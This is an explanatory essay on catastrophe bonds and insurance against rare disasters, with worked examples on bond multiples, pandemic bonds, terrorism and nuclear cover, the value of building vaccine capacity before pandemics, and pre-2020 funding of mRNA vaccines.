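Suppose an insurer in Florida wants $100 million if a severe hurricane strikes within three years. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors such as pension funds and invests the money in government bills. A modelling firm estimates the yearly chance of such a storm, and therefore the expected loss, at 2%. Each year the insurer pays 6% of the sum insured, or $6 million, which is called the bond's spread. If the bills earn 4%, investors receive $10 million a year in total.

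There is a 94% chance that no such storm strikes in three years and the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the insurer takes the money. Storms cost the investors an average of $2 million a year, which leaves them with a return of about 8%, or 4 percentage points more than bills. The ratio of price to expected loss, which traders call the multiple, is:

multiple = spread ÷ expected loss = 6% ÷ 2% = 3

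Whether investors in a catastrophe bond lose money can depend on how a modelling firm classifies a storm's losses. Polacek (2018), in *Catastrophe bonds*, describes Mariah Re, a $100 million bond that covered an American insurer against thunderstorms and tornadoes. Investors would start to lose money when the firm's estimate of the whole industry's losses passed $825 million, and would lose everything at $925 million. After a severe tornado season in 2011, the estimate stood at $836.6 million, which cost investors $11.6 million. A month later, the firm reclassified one Kansas storm's losses from "non-metro" to "metro", a category that counted for more in its formula. This raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and the investors lost all their money.

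Other bonds depend on the insurer's own losses or on a physical measurement such as wind speed. Polacek reports that bonds tied to the insurer's own losses take two to three years to pay on average, compared with three months for the other types. But a bond tied to wind speed may pay nothing to an insurer with heavy losses if the wind was slightly too weak. Bonds that cover an insurer's actual losses avoid that problem, but they give the insurer less reason to choose its customers carefully or dispute their claims. Dieckmann (2011), in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market*, found that investors in bonds tied to the insurer's own losses earned over 1.1 percentage points a year more than investors in other catastrophe bonds.

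### Prices and market size in 2025 and 2026

The average multiple on new bonds has fallen by about two-thirds since its peak in 2023. The figures below come from two reports by the data service Artemis, *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

| Quarter of issue | Average multiple |
|---|---|
| July to September 2021 | 2.05 |
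| July to September 2023 | 6.87 |
| January to March 2025 | 3.54 |
| April to June 2025 | 3.14 |
| July to September 2025 | 2.84 |
| October to December 2025 | 2.44 |
| January to March 2026 | 2.61 |
| April to June 2026 | 2.29 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the average catastrophe bond spread was 6.63% and the average expected loss was about 2.9%, compared with an expected loss of about 2.3% a year earlier. Riskier bonds usually have lower multiples (the spread divided by the expected loss), so the rise in expected loss explains part of the fall in the average multiple. But Artemis also found lower multiples among bonds of similar risk.

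Insurers issued a record $25.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in 2025, and investors held $61.3 billion at the end of that year. Their holdings reached $65.6 billion in June 2026 and $67.6 billion by late November, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Most of the money covers hurricanes and other disasters in the United States.

Bonds that cover the rarest disasters have the highest multiples. In the second quarters of 2023 and 2024, many bonds with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10. The riskiest new bond in the second quarter of 2026 had an expected loss of 13.09% and a spread of 26%, a multiple of 2.

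Investors could produce this pattern without exaggerating small risks. Suppose they want 2 percentage points above the expected loss on any bond, as payment for studying it and tying up their money. A bond with an expected loss of 5% then pays 7%, or 1.4 times the expected loss, while one with an expected loss of 0.1% pays 2.1%, or 21 times the expected loss.

### Why the multiple exceeds one

A hurricane is a local disaster, so the risk premium should be small. Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, cost $100 billion to $200 billion, or about 1% to 2% of annual US consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, a 2% fall in everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar only 8% more valuable, so the price of coverage should be about 1.1 times the expected loss.

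Dieckmann gets closer to actual prices by using Campbell and Cochrane's theory that people judge their consumption against its recent level. If a family regards 90% of its usual spending as essential, a 2% fall removes a fifth of the rest. In his model, disasters that cut consumption by 1% to 3% can explain a reasonable level of spreads. He also found that catastrophe bonds tended to do better when consumption grew faster, though the quarterly correlation was a modest 27.5%. Polacek notes that the 2008 financial crisis barely affected catastrophe bond prices, except for bonds that depended on Lehman Brothers. Fear of a poorer economy is therefore unlikely to fully explain what investors charge.

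The capital that insurers need is probably a larger cost. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and each house has a 1% chance of being destroyed this year. Expected claims are $200 million. If the houses burn down independently, claims will almost never exceed $220 million. If a single storm would destroy all of them, expected claims are still $200 million, but the insurer needs $20 billion to be able to pay them. If investors want 3% a year on top of expected claims for putting that $20 billion at risk, the cost rises by $600 million. Storm cover then costs 4 times expected claims, while fire cover costs barely more than expected claims.

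An insurer can reduce this cost by covering many places that are unlikely to suffer disasters at the same time. *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2006) gives an example with two customers. One has a 10% chance of losing $100 and the other has a 1% chance. Both lose in only one year in 1,000, so an insurer with $150 can promise each of them $100 and still pay more than 99% of expected claims. Two catastrophe bonds would need $200 to make the same promises, because money set aside for one bond can't pay claims on the other. This makes bonds look like an expensive form of insurance.

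The advantage of catastrophe bonds is that payment is certain. If the insurer in the example runs out of money, it pays both customers the same share of their claims. The customer with the 1% risk gets back 97.5 cents per dollar of expected claims, and the other gets 99.75 cents. She gets less because a larger share of her losses comes in the year when the insurer fails. If $50 of the insurer's money goes into a bond for her instead, she gets back 98.3 cents. Bonds are most useful to buyers whose own disasters are likely to bankrupt their insurer.

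Doubt about the models can also raise the price. If a model's expected loss is 2%, but investors think 1% and 5% are equally likely, their own estimate is 3%. A 6% spread is then twice the loss they expect, though it is three times the model's figure.

In *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025), the banker William Dubinsky says that past losses have roughly matched the models' predictions. That is somewhat reassuring, but the bonds have existed only since 1997, and the worst disasters they cover may not have happened yet. Even Katrina triggered only one of the nine bonds that covered the Gulf region. Investors have done well so far, with the main index of catastrophe bonds returning an average of 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026, including interest on the collateral, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr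 zu* (2026).

### Price jumps after a disaster

Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell concluded in the 1990s that catastrophe cover becomes more expensive after a disaster mainly because reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) have less capital left to supply it. They studied contracts from 1970 to 1994 in which American insurers bought this cover. The other explanation they considered, that insurers want more cover because they now expect larger losses, mattered less. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, prices rose even for cover with little exposure to hurricanes, which is hard to explain by what people had learned about hurricanes.

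Dieckmann found something similar in the prices of 61 catastrophe bonds around the time of Katrina. The price of cover against earthquakes and other non-windstorm risks also rose, although a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico is not evidence about the chance of an earthquake in California. In his model, about a third of the reaction comes from investors becoming more cautious after the loss. A shortage of capital could account for much of the rest, but he did not measure it.

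High prices eventually attract new money. Polacek reports that insurers issued an average of $1.2 billion of catastrophe bonds a year from 1997 to 2005, then $4.7 billion in 2006 and $7.1 billion in 2007. The cycle repeated after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022. Spreads rose to about 11% in early 2023, then fell to 5.2% by February 2026, roughly their level before the storm, according to Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022*.

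Ian is a less clean test than Katrina because interest rates and rebuilding costs were also rising in 2022. But the spread doubled and then returned to its old level within about three years. It should not have fallen so soon if it had risen because investors had learned that Florida was more dangerous. The spread at any one time is therefore a poor measure of hurricane risk.

### Cover that insurers withdrew

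Insurers sometimes raise prices and then refuse to sell cover. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted eight insurers. The 1994 Northridge earthquake caused $12.5 billion of insured losses, more than Californian insurers had collected in earthquake premiums over the previous 80 years. Many insurers then left Florida and California or reduced their cover there, and both states set up public funds to take on much of the risk.

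Even where cover is available, insurers tend not to buy it for their largest possible losses. Froot considered this a puzzle because economic theory says a buyer should bear small losses and insure against ruinous ones. The high multiples charged for covering the rarest losses are one likely reason. In *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually*, Verisk uses its own model to estimate that only about 38% of the world's economic losses from natural catastrophes are insured.

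#### Terrorism

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion, which they had enough capital to pay. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned a large reinsurer, told shareholders that the company had overlooked or dismissed the possibility of such losses when it set prices.

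Reinsurers began to exclude terrorism within months of the September 11 attacks, and most states allowed insurers to do the same. Insurers can use a century of records to estimate how often hurricanes strike, but they have no comparable way to estimate what terrorists will attempt. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the federal government to sharing the largest losses.

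Under the version that runs to the end of 2027, an insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums on the relevant types of policy, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $1.2 billion of terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The scheme applies only if the whole industry loses more than $200 million, and it doesn't cover industry losses beyond $100 billion.

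According to the insurance broker Marsh, the share of its American clients with terrorism cover rose from about 27% in 2003 to nearly 60% in 2005. But the premiums are not a full market price for terrorism risk, because the government charges nothing in advance for covering its part of the losses and recovers some of its costs from policyholders only after an attack.

#### Pandemics

Insurers also withdrew pandemic cover after a relatively small loss. Some businesses successfully claimed for income lost during the 2003 SARS outbreak, and in 2006 American insurers introduced a standard exclusion for virus losses. Businesses could still get cover if they asked for it. In 2018 Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the disease-modelling company Metabiota launched a product that would replace income lost in an epidemic, but almost no one bought it before COVID-19.

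The Wimbledon tennis tournament reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years for cancellation insurance that included pandemics, and received about $141 million when it cancelled the 2020 event. Most companies did not buy such insurance. They had never lost income to a pandemic and had more urgent uses for the money. Some may also have expected the government to rescue them.

If many more businesses had bought insurance against pandemic closures, insurers would soon have run out of money to pay the claims. In April 2020, an American insurers' trade association estimated that closures were costing businesses with fewer than 100 employees $255 billion to $431 billion a month. The industry had about $800 billion of capital to cover every kind of claim. The association had an interest in making the losses look uninsurable, but even half its lower figure would have used up that capital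 in just over six months. A pandemic closes businesses everywhere at once, so insuring customers in many regions does little to reduce an insurer's risk.

#### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to fund aid to poor countries if a pandemic struck. Donor governments, mainly Japan and Germany, paid for this insurance. The safer class of bonds, worth $225 million, covered flu and coronaviruses and paid investors 6.5 percentage points above a standard interest rate. The riskier class, worth $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases and paid 11.1 points above it.

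For a coronavirus, the bonds paid out only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, the number of cases was growing, and enough people had died, including at least 20 in a second country. On 17 April 2020, 11 weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, the firm responsible for the calculations confirmed that COVID-19 had met these conditions on 31 March. Investors in the riskier class lost all their money, while those in the safer class lost a sixth of theirs. Together with related contracts, the bonds provided $196 million for 64 countries, or about $3 million each.

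Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the scheme served investors better than the countries at risk. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the bank, called the bonds "financial goofiness". An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo eventually killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the bonds, because it caused too few deaths in a second country. A separate, donor-funded part of the scheme did pay out.

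The bonds paid out $132.5 million, while the spreads on both classes came to about $25 million a year, or $75 million over the three-year term. The claim that donors got nothing for their money is therefore wrong. Jonas's objection about timing is stronger, because money does most to contain an outbreak in its first weeks, when these bonds could not pay. A looser trigger would have helped, but investors would have demanded a higher spread, and donors could have put that money directly into disease surveillance.

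#### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators. Private insurers cover the first $500 million of damage to the public from an accident. If that isn't enough, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total roughly $15.8 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond the combined total of about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

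In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and off-site clean-up for the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than $100 billion, at least six times the American cap. Because of the cap, operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, which are also the hardest to price. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor to operators. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised this to about $2 million in 1998. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers disagreed about the chance and cost of accidents that have never happened in the United States.

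### Does insurance make people prepare?

Anyone who sells cover against a disaster has a reason to prevent it, and customers have more reason to prevent it when their premiums are a high multiple of expected losses. Suppose a stronger roof costs $10,000 and reduces expected storm claims by $200 a year. If the premium falls by the same $200, the roof pays for itself in 50 years. If the premium is three times the expected loss and falls in proportion, the owner saves $600 a year and recovers the cost in about 17 years.

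Insurers have sometimes paid for prevention directly. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Boiler explosions later became much rarer, although better materials and state laws also helped.

In a more recent example, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspects and grades their plants, and the industry's own mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, uses those grades when it sets premiums. Under the pooled layer of liability insurance, each operator would also have to pay for an accident at any other plant, which gives operators a further reason to care about one another's safety. But they also feared that another accident would lead the government to close their reactors, so insurance was probably not the main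 reason for the inspections.

There is better data on roofs in Alabama. Researchers at the University of Alabama studied insurance claims in the state from Hurricane Sally in 2020. Homes that met FORTIFIED, a voluntary standard that requires stronger roofs, were 55% to 74% less likely to have a claim. This is good evidence that the roofs work, but weaker evidence that insurers caused people to build them, because Alabama requires insurers to give discounts for such homes and gives owners grants of up to $10,000.

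An insurer acting alone has less reason to pay for a new roof, because policies usually last a year and a customer with a safer house can then move to a competitor. Hintze describes an attempt to solve this problem in North Carolina, where a state-created insurance pool issued a $600 million catastrophe bond in 2025. The pool takes customers whom private insurers avoid, so it gains if a stronger roof lets one of them switch to a private insurer. If losses stay low, the bond's investors give up interest equal to 0.35% of the bond, or $2.1 million, to help fund roof upgrades. That is enough for about 210 roofs at $10,000 each.

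Insurance could also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. In 2017, Paul Hudson and colleagues looked for this in German and American household surveys and found little sign of it for natural disasters. Insured households were often better prepared than uninsured ones. Cautious people may be more likely both to buy insurance and to prepare, so the result is evidence against widespread carelessness but doesn't show that insurance makes people prepare.

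Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can act as private safety regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often regulate safety well, because they collect data on losses and can charge careless customers more. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often lack the data or the incentive, and that raising prices or limiting cover is usually cheaper for them. The history of rare catastrophes mostly supports Abraham and Schwarcz. An insurer with thousands of storm claims can work out how much a stronger roof reduces losses, but nobody has comparable data for pandemics or major terrorist attacks. After SARS and the September 2001 attacks, insurers mainly responded by excluding those risks from their cover.

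## When is it worth building capacity before a catastrophe?

Insurance can pay a hospital once a pandemic begins, but the hospital can't buy vaccines that no factory can make. Someone has to build the factory beforehand and keep it ready for a disaster that may not come. Standby capacity can also include stockpiles, trained staff or designs. Most of it will sit idle for years, so the case for paying early depends on what would be lost by waiting.

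### Option value in both directions

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for decisions about nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. A landowner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it can't bring it back if people later find they valued it. The chance to learn is therefore a reason to delay clearing the forest, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

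Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in 1994. A company that builds a specialised plant can't recover its money if demand is lower than expected, so it should sometimes wait even when the plant looks profitable. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how this argument relates to the earlier work on nature.

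Waiting to build standby capacity can also close off a choice. If a pandemic starts before the plant exists, it is too late to have one ready. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that both the costs and the benefits of a project can be irreversible.

Suppose a government is considering a $100 million plant for one type of vaccine, which a better technology will replace in four years. Each year has a 2% chance of a pandemic in which a working plant would save $5 billion, so a plant that works is worth $100 million a year. There is a 50% chance that the vaccine doesn't work at all, and a trial will settle the question in a year. Ignoring interest, the average gains are:

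build now = 50% × $400 million − $100 million = $100 million

wait for the trial = 50% × ($300 million − $100 million) = $100 million

Without the trial, waiting a year and then building would gain only $50 million on average. Learning from the trial therefore adds $50 million, but the year without protection costs the same amount, so waiting and building now are equally good. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 1%, waiting is better by $25 million, and if it is 4%, building now is better by $50 million.

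The example assumes that the trial result arrives whether or not the government builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay depends on information arriving this way. If people can learn only by building, they learn nothing by waiting. Vaccine manufacturing is partly like this, because technicians need practice in a particular plant before it produces reliably.

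### Warning time against building time

Waiting to build capacity costs little if a warning will come early enough to finish building before the catastrophe. Suppose a plant takes 12 months to build, and each month without its output during an emergency costs society $20 billion.

| Warning before the emergency | Months without the plant | Loss from having waited |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | $0 |
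| 7 months | 5 | $100 billion |
| 2 months | 10 | $200 billion |
| None | 12 | $240 billion |

If a plant takes a year to build, a government that can rely on a year's warning should wait for the warning before building. It can still build after a two-month warning, but the plant will open ten months late. The useful warning also starts only when the government decides to act, so spending three months confirming the first signs of danger leaves three months less to build.

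COVID-19 came with very little warning, and vaccine capacity took a long time to build. Share prices gave governments about two extra weeks of warning. About two years passed between the detection of the virus and the production of enough vaccine to immunise 70% of the world, according to Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. Most of that time went on expanding production, not on discovering or approving vaccines. By contrast, if astronomers spotted an asteroid 30 years before it arrived, much of the spending could wait until they had measured its path.

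### A standby plant

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. A standby plant costs $1 billion to build and $50 million a year to maintain. Each year there is a 2% chance of an emergency that requires the plant. The emergency would come with only two months' warning, so having the plant ready is worth $200 billion to society each time, of which the owner can collect only $5 billion. The plant can be reused after an emergency. The discount rate is 10%, so a fixed yearly sum that continues forever is worth ten times the yearly amount.

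cost = $1 billion + 10 × $50 million = $1.5 billion

value to society = 10 × 2% × $200 billion = $40 billion

value to the owner = 10 × 2% × $5 billion = $1 billion

The plant's value to society is $38.5 billion more than its cost, but its value to its owner is $0.5 billion less than its cost. The next table shows value minus cost, in billions of dollars, for other probabilities and amounts the owner might collect.

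| Yearly chance of use | Owner collects $5bn | Owner collects $10bn | Owner collects $20bn | Society gains $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −1.25 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| 2% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| 3% | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 98.5 |

If the yearly chance of an emergency is 2%, the owner breaks even by collecting $7.5 billion when one happens, or 3.75% of what the plant is worth to society. If the owner can collect only $5 billion, the chance has to reach 3%. Society breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.075%, or one emergency in about 1,300 years. Between 0.075% and 3%, society would benefit from the plant, but an owner who can collect only $5 billion would lose money by building it.

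Uncertainty about the probability therefore matters much more to the owner than to society. Whether the chance is 1% or 5% determines whether the owner should build, but society should want the plant in either case. The length of the delay also hardly matters to society. At $20 billion for each month of delay and a 2% chance, the plant pays for itself if building it early avoids a delay of more than about 11 days.

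The owner's decision also depends on the discount rate. An owner who accepts a return below 5% would build the plant even at a 2% chance and $5 billion per use. Investors might accept a low return because the plant, like a put option, earns money in bad times. They would break even if a dollar were worth 1.5 times as much to them during the emergency as it usually is. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, consumption would have to fall by about 10% for that to happen. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the output lost to COVID-19 at 3.6% of world output a year, and an equal fall in consumption would raise the value of a dollar by only about 16%.

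Once the plant is built, it brings in an average of $100 million a year and costs $50 million a year to maintain, so keeping it is worth $500 million to the owner. The owner would keep it unless somebody offered more than that for the site and equipment. Paying the owner to refuse such an offer can be much cheaper than building a new plant later.

### What vaccine capacity was worth during COVID-19

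Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated the value of factories that could make a given number of vaccine courses a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs. They assumed that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month. They also assumed that vaccinating the first quarter of a country's population would remove 40% to 60% of that country's loss, because the most vulnerable people would be vaccinated first, and that vaccinating 70% would remove all of it. They then added up the losses avoided over 2021 and 2022.

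| Yearly capacity | Total benefit | Benefit of the last billion courses | Time to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion courses | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 66 months |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 34 months |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 23 months |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 18 months |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 14 months |

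Castillo and colleagues' main case assumed capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses a year, with half ready in January 2021 and half in April. They estimated the benefit at $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity, while governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. Having all of the capacity ready in January would have added $1.3 trillion to the benefit.

The $5,800 is an average, so it is a poor guide to whether one more factory is worth building. Adding another billion courses of yearly capacity to the 3 billion brought a benefit of $989 each if production started in April and $576 if it started in July. Both figures are still many times the price, but the value of capacity falls quickly when it arrives late.

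The assumed monthly loss matters most, because every benefit in the model is proportional to it. Castillo and colleagues assume $1 trillion. In their *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), they also try $500 billion, which counts only lost output, and they get $2.6 trillion and $3.5 trillion by extending two American estimates of wider losses to the whole world. Their $1 trillion is cautious compared with those two figures, although both assume that losses elsewhere bear the same relation to output as in the United States.

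The order in which people receive vaccines matters less. If every vaccination up to 70% of people is equally valuable, the benefit of 3 billion courses falls from $17.4 trillion to $15.6 trillion, but an extra billion from April becomes worth $1.4 trillion instead of $989 billion. The assumption that all losses end at 70% is harder to defend, because COVID-19 kept spreading in countries that had vaccinated a larger share. The model's estimated benefits therefore probably include some losses that vaccines could not have prevented.

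### What it is worth to prepare for the next pandemic

Castillo and colleagues studied a pandemic that was already under way. An investor who builds capacity before a pandemic also has to account for the years without one, which Glennerster and colleagues did in three steps.

They first estimated how often pandemics strike. From research by Marco Marani and colleagues on epidemics since 1600, they took the relative frequency of large and small epidemics over the whole period and the overall frequency of epidemics over the latest 20 years. Together, these give a yearly chance of about 1% for a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19.

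They then priced the losses by valuing a life at $1.3 million, using five past epidemics to estimate lost output, and adding the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. The expected loss is equivalent to $712 billion a year, of which deaths account for 73%.

The last step is to compare two ways of responding to the next pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19. One programme builds capacity in advance for 24 billion vaccine courses a year, at a cost of $60 billion and then $5 billion a year. The other starts building only once the pandemic begins. It builds as fast as possible, before anyone knows which vaccines work, but can add capacity for only 4.5 billion courses a year.

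The advance programme is so large because much of it would turn out to be useless. Glennerster and colleagues assume a 20% chance that no vaccine succeeds. If one type succeeds, 30% of the capacity for that type can start at once, 40% can switch over after two to six months, and the rest can't be used. They also assume vaccines would prevent only half the losses.

| Present value, in billions | Build in advance | Wait | Difference |
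|---|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $785 | $246 | $539 |
| Cost, after rent from other uses | $50 | $15 | $35 |
| Net benefit | $735 | $231 | $504 |

The world would reach 70% vaccination about seven months sooner with the advance programme. It would also spend $22 billion during the pandemic instead of $53 billion, because it would have less to build at emergency prices.

Glennerster and colleagues tested the $504 billion gain by changing one assumption at a time.

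| Assumption changed | Gain with a less favourable value | Gain with a more favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of pandemics | $293bn (half) | $749bn (double) |
| Severity of the worst possible pandemic | $402bn (half) | $1,255bn (no limit short of extinction) |
| Share of losses that vaccines prevent | $288bn (30%) | $719bn (70%) |
| Value of a life | $399bn ($1 million) | $609bn ($1.6 million) |
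| Discount rate | $328bn (6%) | $1,045bn (2%) |

The size of the gain depends most on the discount rate and on pandemics worse than any in the data, but whether there is a gain at all hardly depends on either. The extra benefits are about 15 times the extra costs, so waiting would become the better choice only if the benefits fell by more than 90%, for example because pandemics were 20 times rarer than assumed.

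Some later evidence suggests that pandemics are more frequent. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites a model by Nita Madhav and colleagues in which a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 comes at least once every 50 years, and respiratory diseases kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. The mortality losses in the 2023 estimate imply only about 240,000 deaths a year.

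The limit of 4.5 billion courses on emergency building is more questionable, and Glennerster and colleagues don't vary it. If the world could expand much faster next time, perhaps because more engineers now know how to make mRNA vaccines, building in advance would be worth less. The calculation also compares one very large programme with none. Half the programme, at $30 billion up front, would gain $303 billion, so the second $30 billion adds about $200 billion. A government that doubts the larger figures still has a strong case for building the first half.

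A country could also gain by acting alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimate gains of $61 billion ($183 per person) for the United States and $15 billion for Brazil.

### Cheaper ways to be ready

Keeping a finished factory on standby is the most expensive way to save time. In the standby example, if no plant is ready, each month that cheaper preparation cuts from the building time is worth $400 million a year (2% × $20 billion). A few kinds of preparation can save months for much less.

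*Designs* let people do some of the development work in advance. Researchers can develop a prototype vaccine for a known virus, then adapt it when a new, related one appears. But a design doesn't speed up production, which was the slower part of the response to COVID-19.

Trained staff can shorten the months between finishing a plant and running it at full output, but it is difficult to keep their skills current without a working plant to practise in.

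*Trial networks* are groups of hospitals that have already agreed on how to test a new treatment together. They can run ordinary trials in normal years and enrol patients quickly in an emergency. Like designs, they save time mostly before large-scale production.

Cheap preparation, such as designs and training, can also make it sensible to delay building an expensive standby plant. If this preparation cuts the building time from 12 months to 7, and the government still gets two months' warning, a standby plant saves five months instead of ten. Its net benefit to society then falls from $38.5 billion to $18.5 billion. If the building time fell to two months, the government could safely wait for the warning before building.

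*Plants with another everyday use* can pay for part of their upkeep. If the standby plant earned about $50 million a year from ordinary work, its owner would break even. Regular production also shows whether the equipment works. Some of the reserve vaccine capacity governments had paid for failed during COVID-19.

Plants with an everyday use may not be available in a catastrophe, because their usual product may be too important to interrupt. Very few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to COVID-19 vaccines. There may also be too little everyday work to keep extra plants in use. Glennerster and colleagues assume that owners recover 70% of their capacity costs by renting plants out between pandemics, even though the programme's capacity is in addition to what ordinary vaccination requires. If nobody rented the plants, by their figures, costs would rise by about $100 billion and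 the gain would fall to about $400 billion. The programme would still be worthwhile for the world, but a private owner who relied on that rent could be ruined.

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A government that approved every project whose benefits exceeded its costs could end up spending too much. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless somebody prevents them. Each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that later date. If consumption starts at 100, the choices are:

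| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 |
| Both | 42.25 | 42.25 |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe while the other remained. Each project costs 35%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But people do best by preventing only one, because paying for it leaves them poorer, and preventing the other is then worth only 33% of what they have left.

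Other dangers can also strengthen the case for a project. People would give up 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% if a second one also threatened, because they would expect to be poorer and so to need the saved consumption more.

Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply", once both are converted into changes in well-being. Under this rule, choosing the best project first and then adding others can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, preventing catastrophe A costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Preventing B costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths, and the same is true of C. A is the best choice if society can prevent only one, but preventing just B and C is better than any other combination, including preventing all three.

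Small projects cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many separate catastrophes, and preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. Society should prevent 17 of them if the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, but only 6 if the coefficient is 4.

This is a weak objection to vaccine capacity. The $60 billion programme would cost about 0.06% of one year's world output to build, and its extra benefits are about 15 times its extra costs. With a coefficient of 2, other projects could rule it out only if people would give up more than about 93% of their consumption for the benefits of those projects. The rule matters more for expensive projects whose benefits only slightly exceed their costs. It also favours capacity that works against several dangers, such as laboratories that can identify both natural outbreaks and biological attacks, because society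 pays for it once.

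## Has private money built capacity before disasters struck?

In the standby example, society gained $38.5 billion from a plant that would have lost its owner $0.5 billion. Private firms have still paid for some capacity of this kind, and five cases suggest when they do. Five hand-picked cases can't give a success rate, especially since prevented disasters rarely become well known.

### mRNA vaccines before 2020

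Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions that cells follow to make a protein. Once researchers can deliver mRNA safely into the body, they can adapt a vaccine to a new virus by changing the instructions, so work on one disease can also help prepare for another.

Moderna, an American company founded in 2010, did much of this work with private money. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, testified that private investment before the pandemic totaled $3.8 billion (Bancel 2023, *Hearing before the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee*). When he joined in 2011, he thought the company had about a 5% chance of getting a product approved. It lost money every year until 2021.

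Those investors were paying mainly for ordinary medicine. In its 2019 shareholder letter, Moderna described work on cytomegalovirus (a common infection that can harm unborn babies), rare diseases and autoimmune diseases. Its president, Hoge (2021), said in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* that the company had also worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, but this was a small part of its work.

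Public agencies paid more directly for protection against epidemics. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) found that before 2020 the American government spent $337 million, in 2022 dollars, on work that led directly to the vaccines. The National Institutes of Health spent $116 million of that, mostly on basic research. BARDA, the federal agency that funds vaccines and drugs for health emergencies, awarded Moderna $148 million for a Zika vaccine, and the Defense Department gave $72 million to Moderna and the German company CureVac.

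Charities gave less. The Gates Foundation gave Moderna a $20 million grant in 2016 for work on HIV. CEPI, a coalition that governments and foundations launched in 2017 to develop epidemic vaccines, promised CureVac up to $34 million in 2019.

On these figures, Moderna's investors put in about 11 times as much as the US government. The comparison overstates the investors' share, because their money covered every drug Moderna was developing and Lalani and colleagues left out $5.9 billion of indirectly related research grants. Moderna's own figure for public support is lower. Hoge puts its grants from BARDA and the Defense Department's research agency at about $58 million, perhaps because Moderna never drew the whole Zika award.

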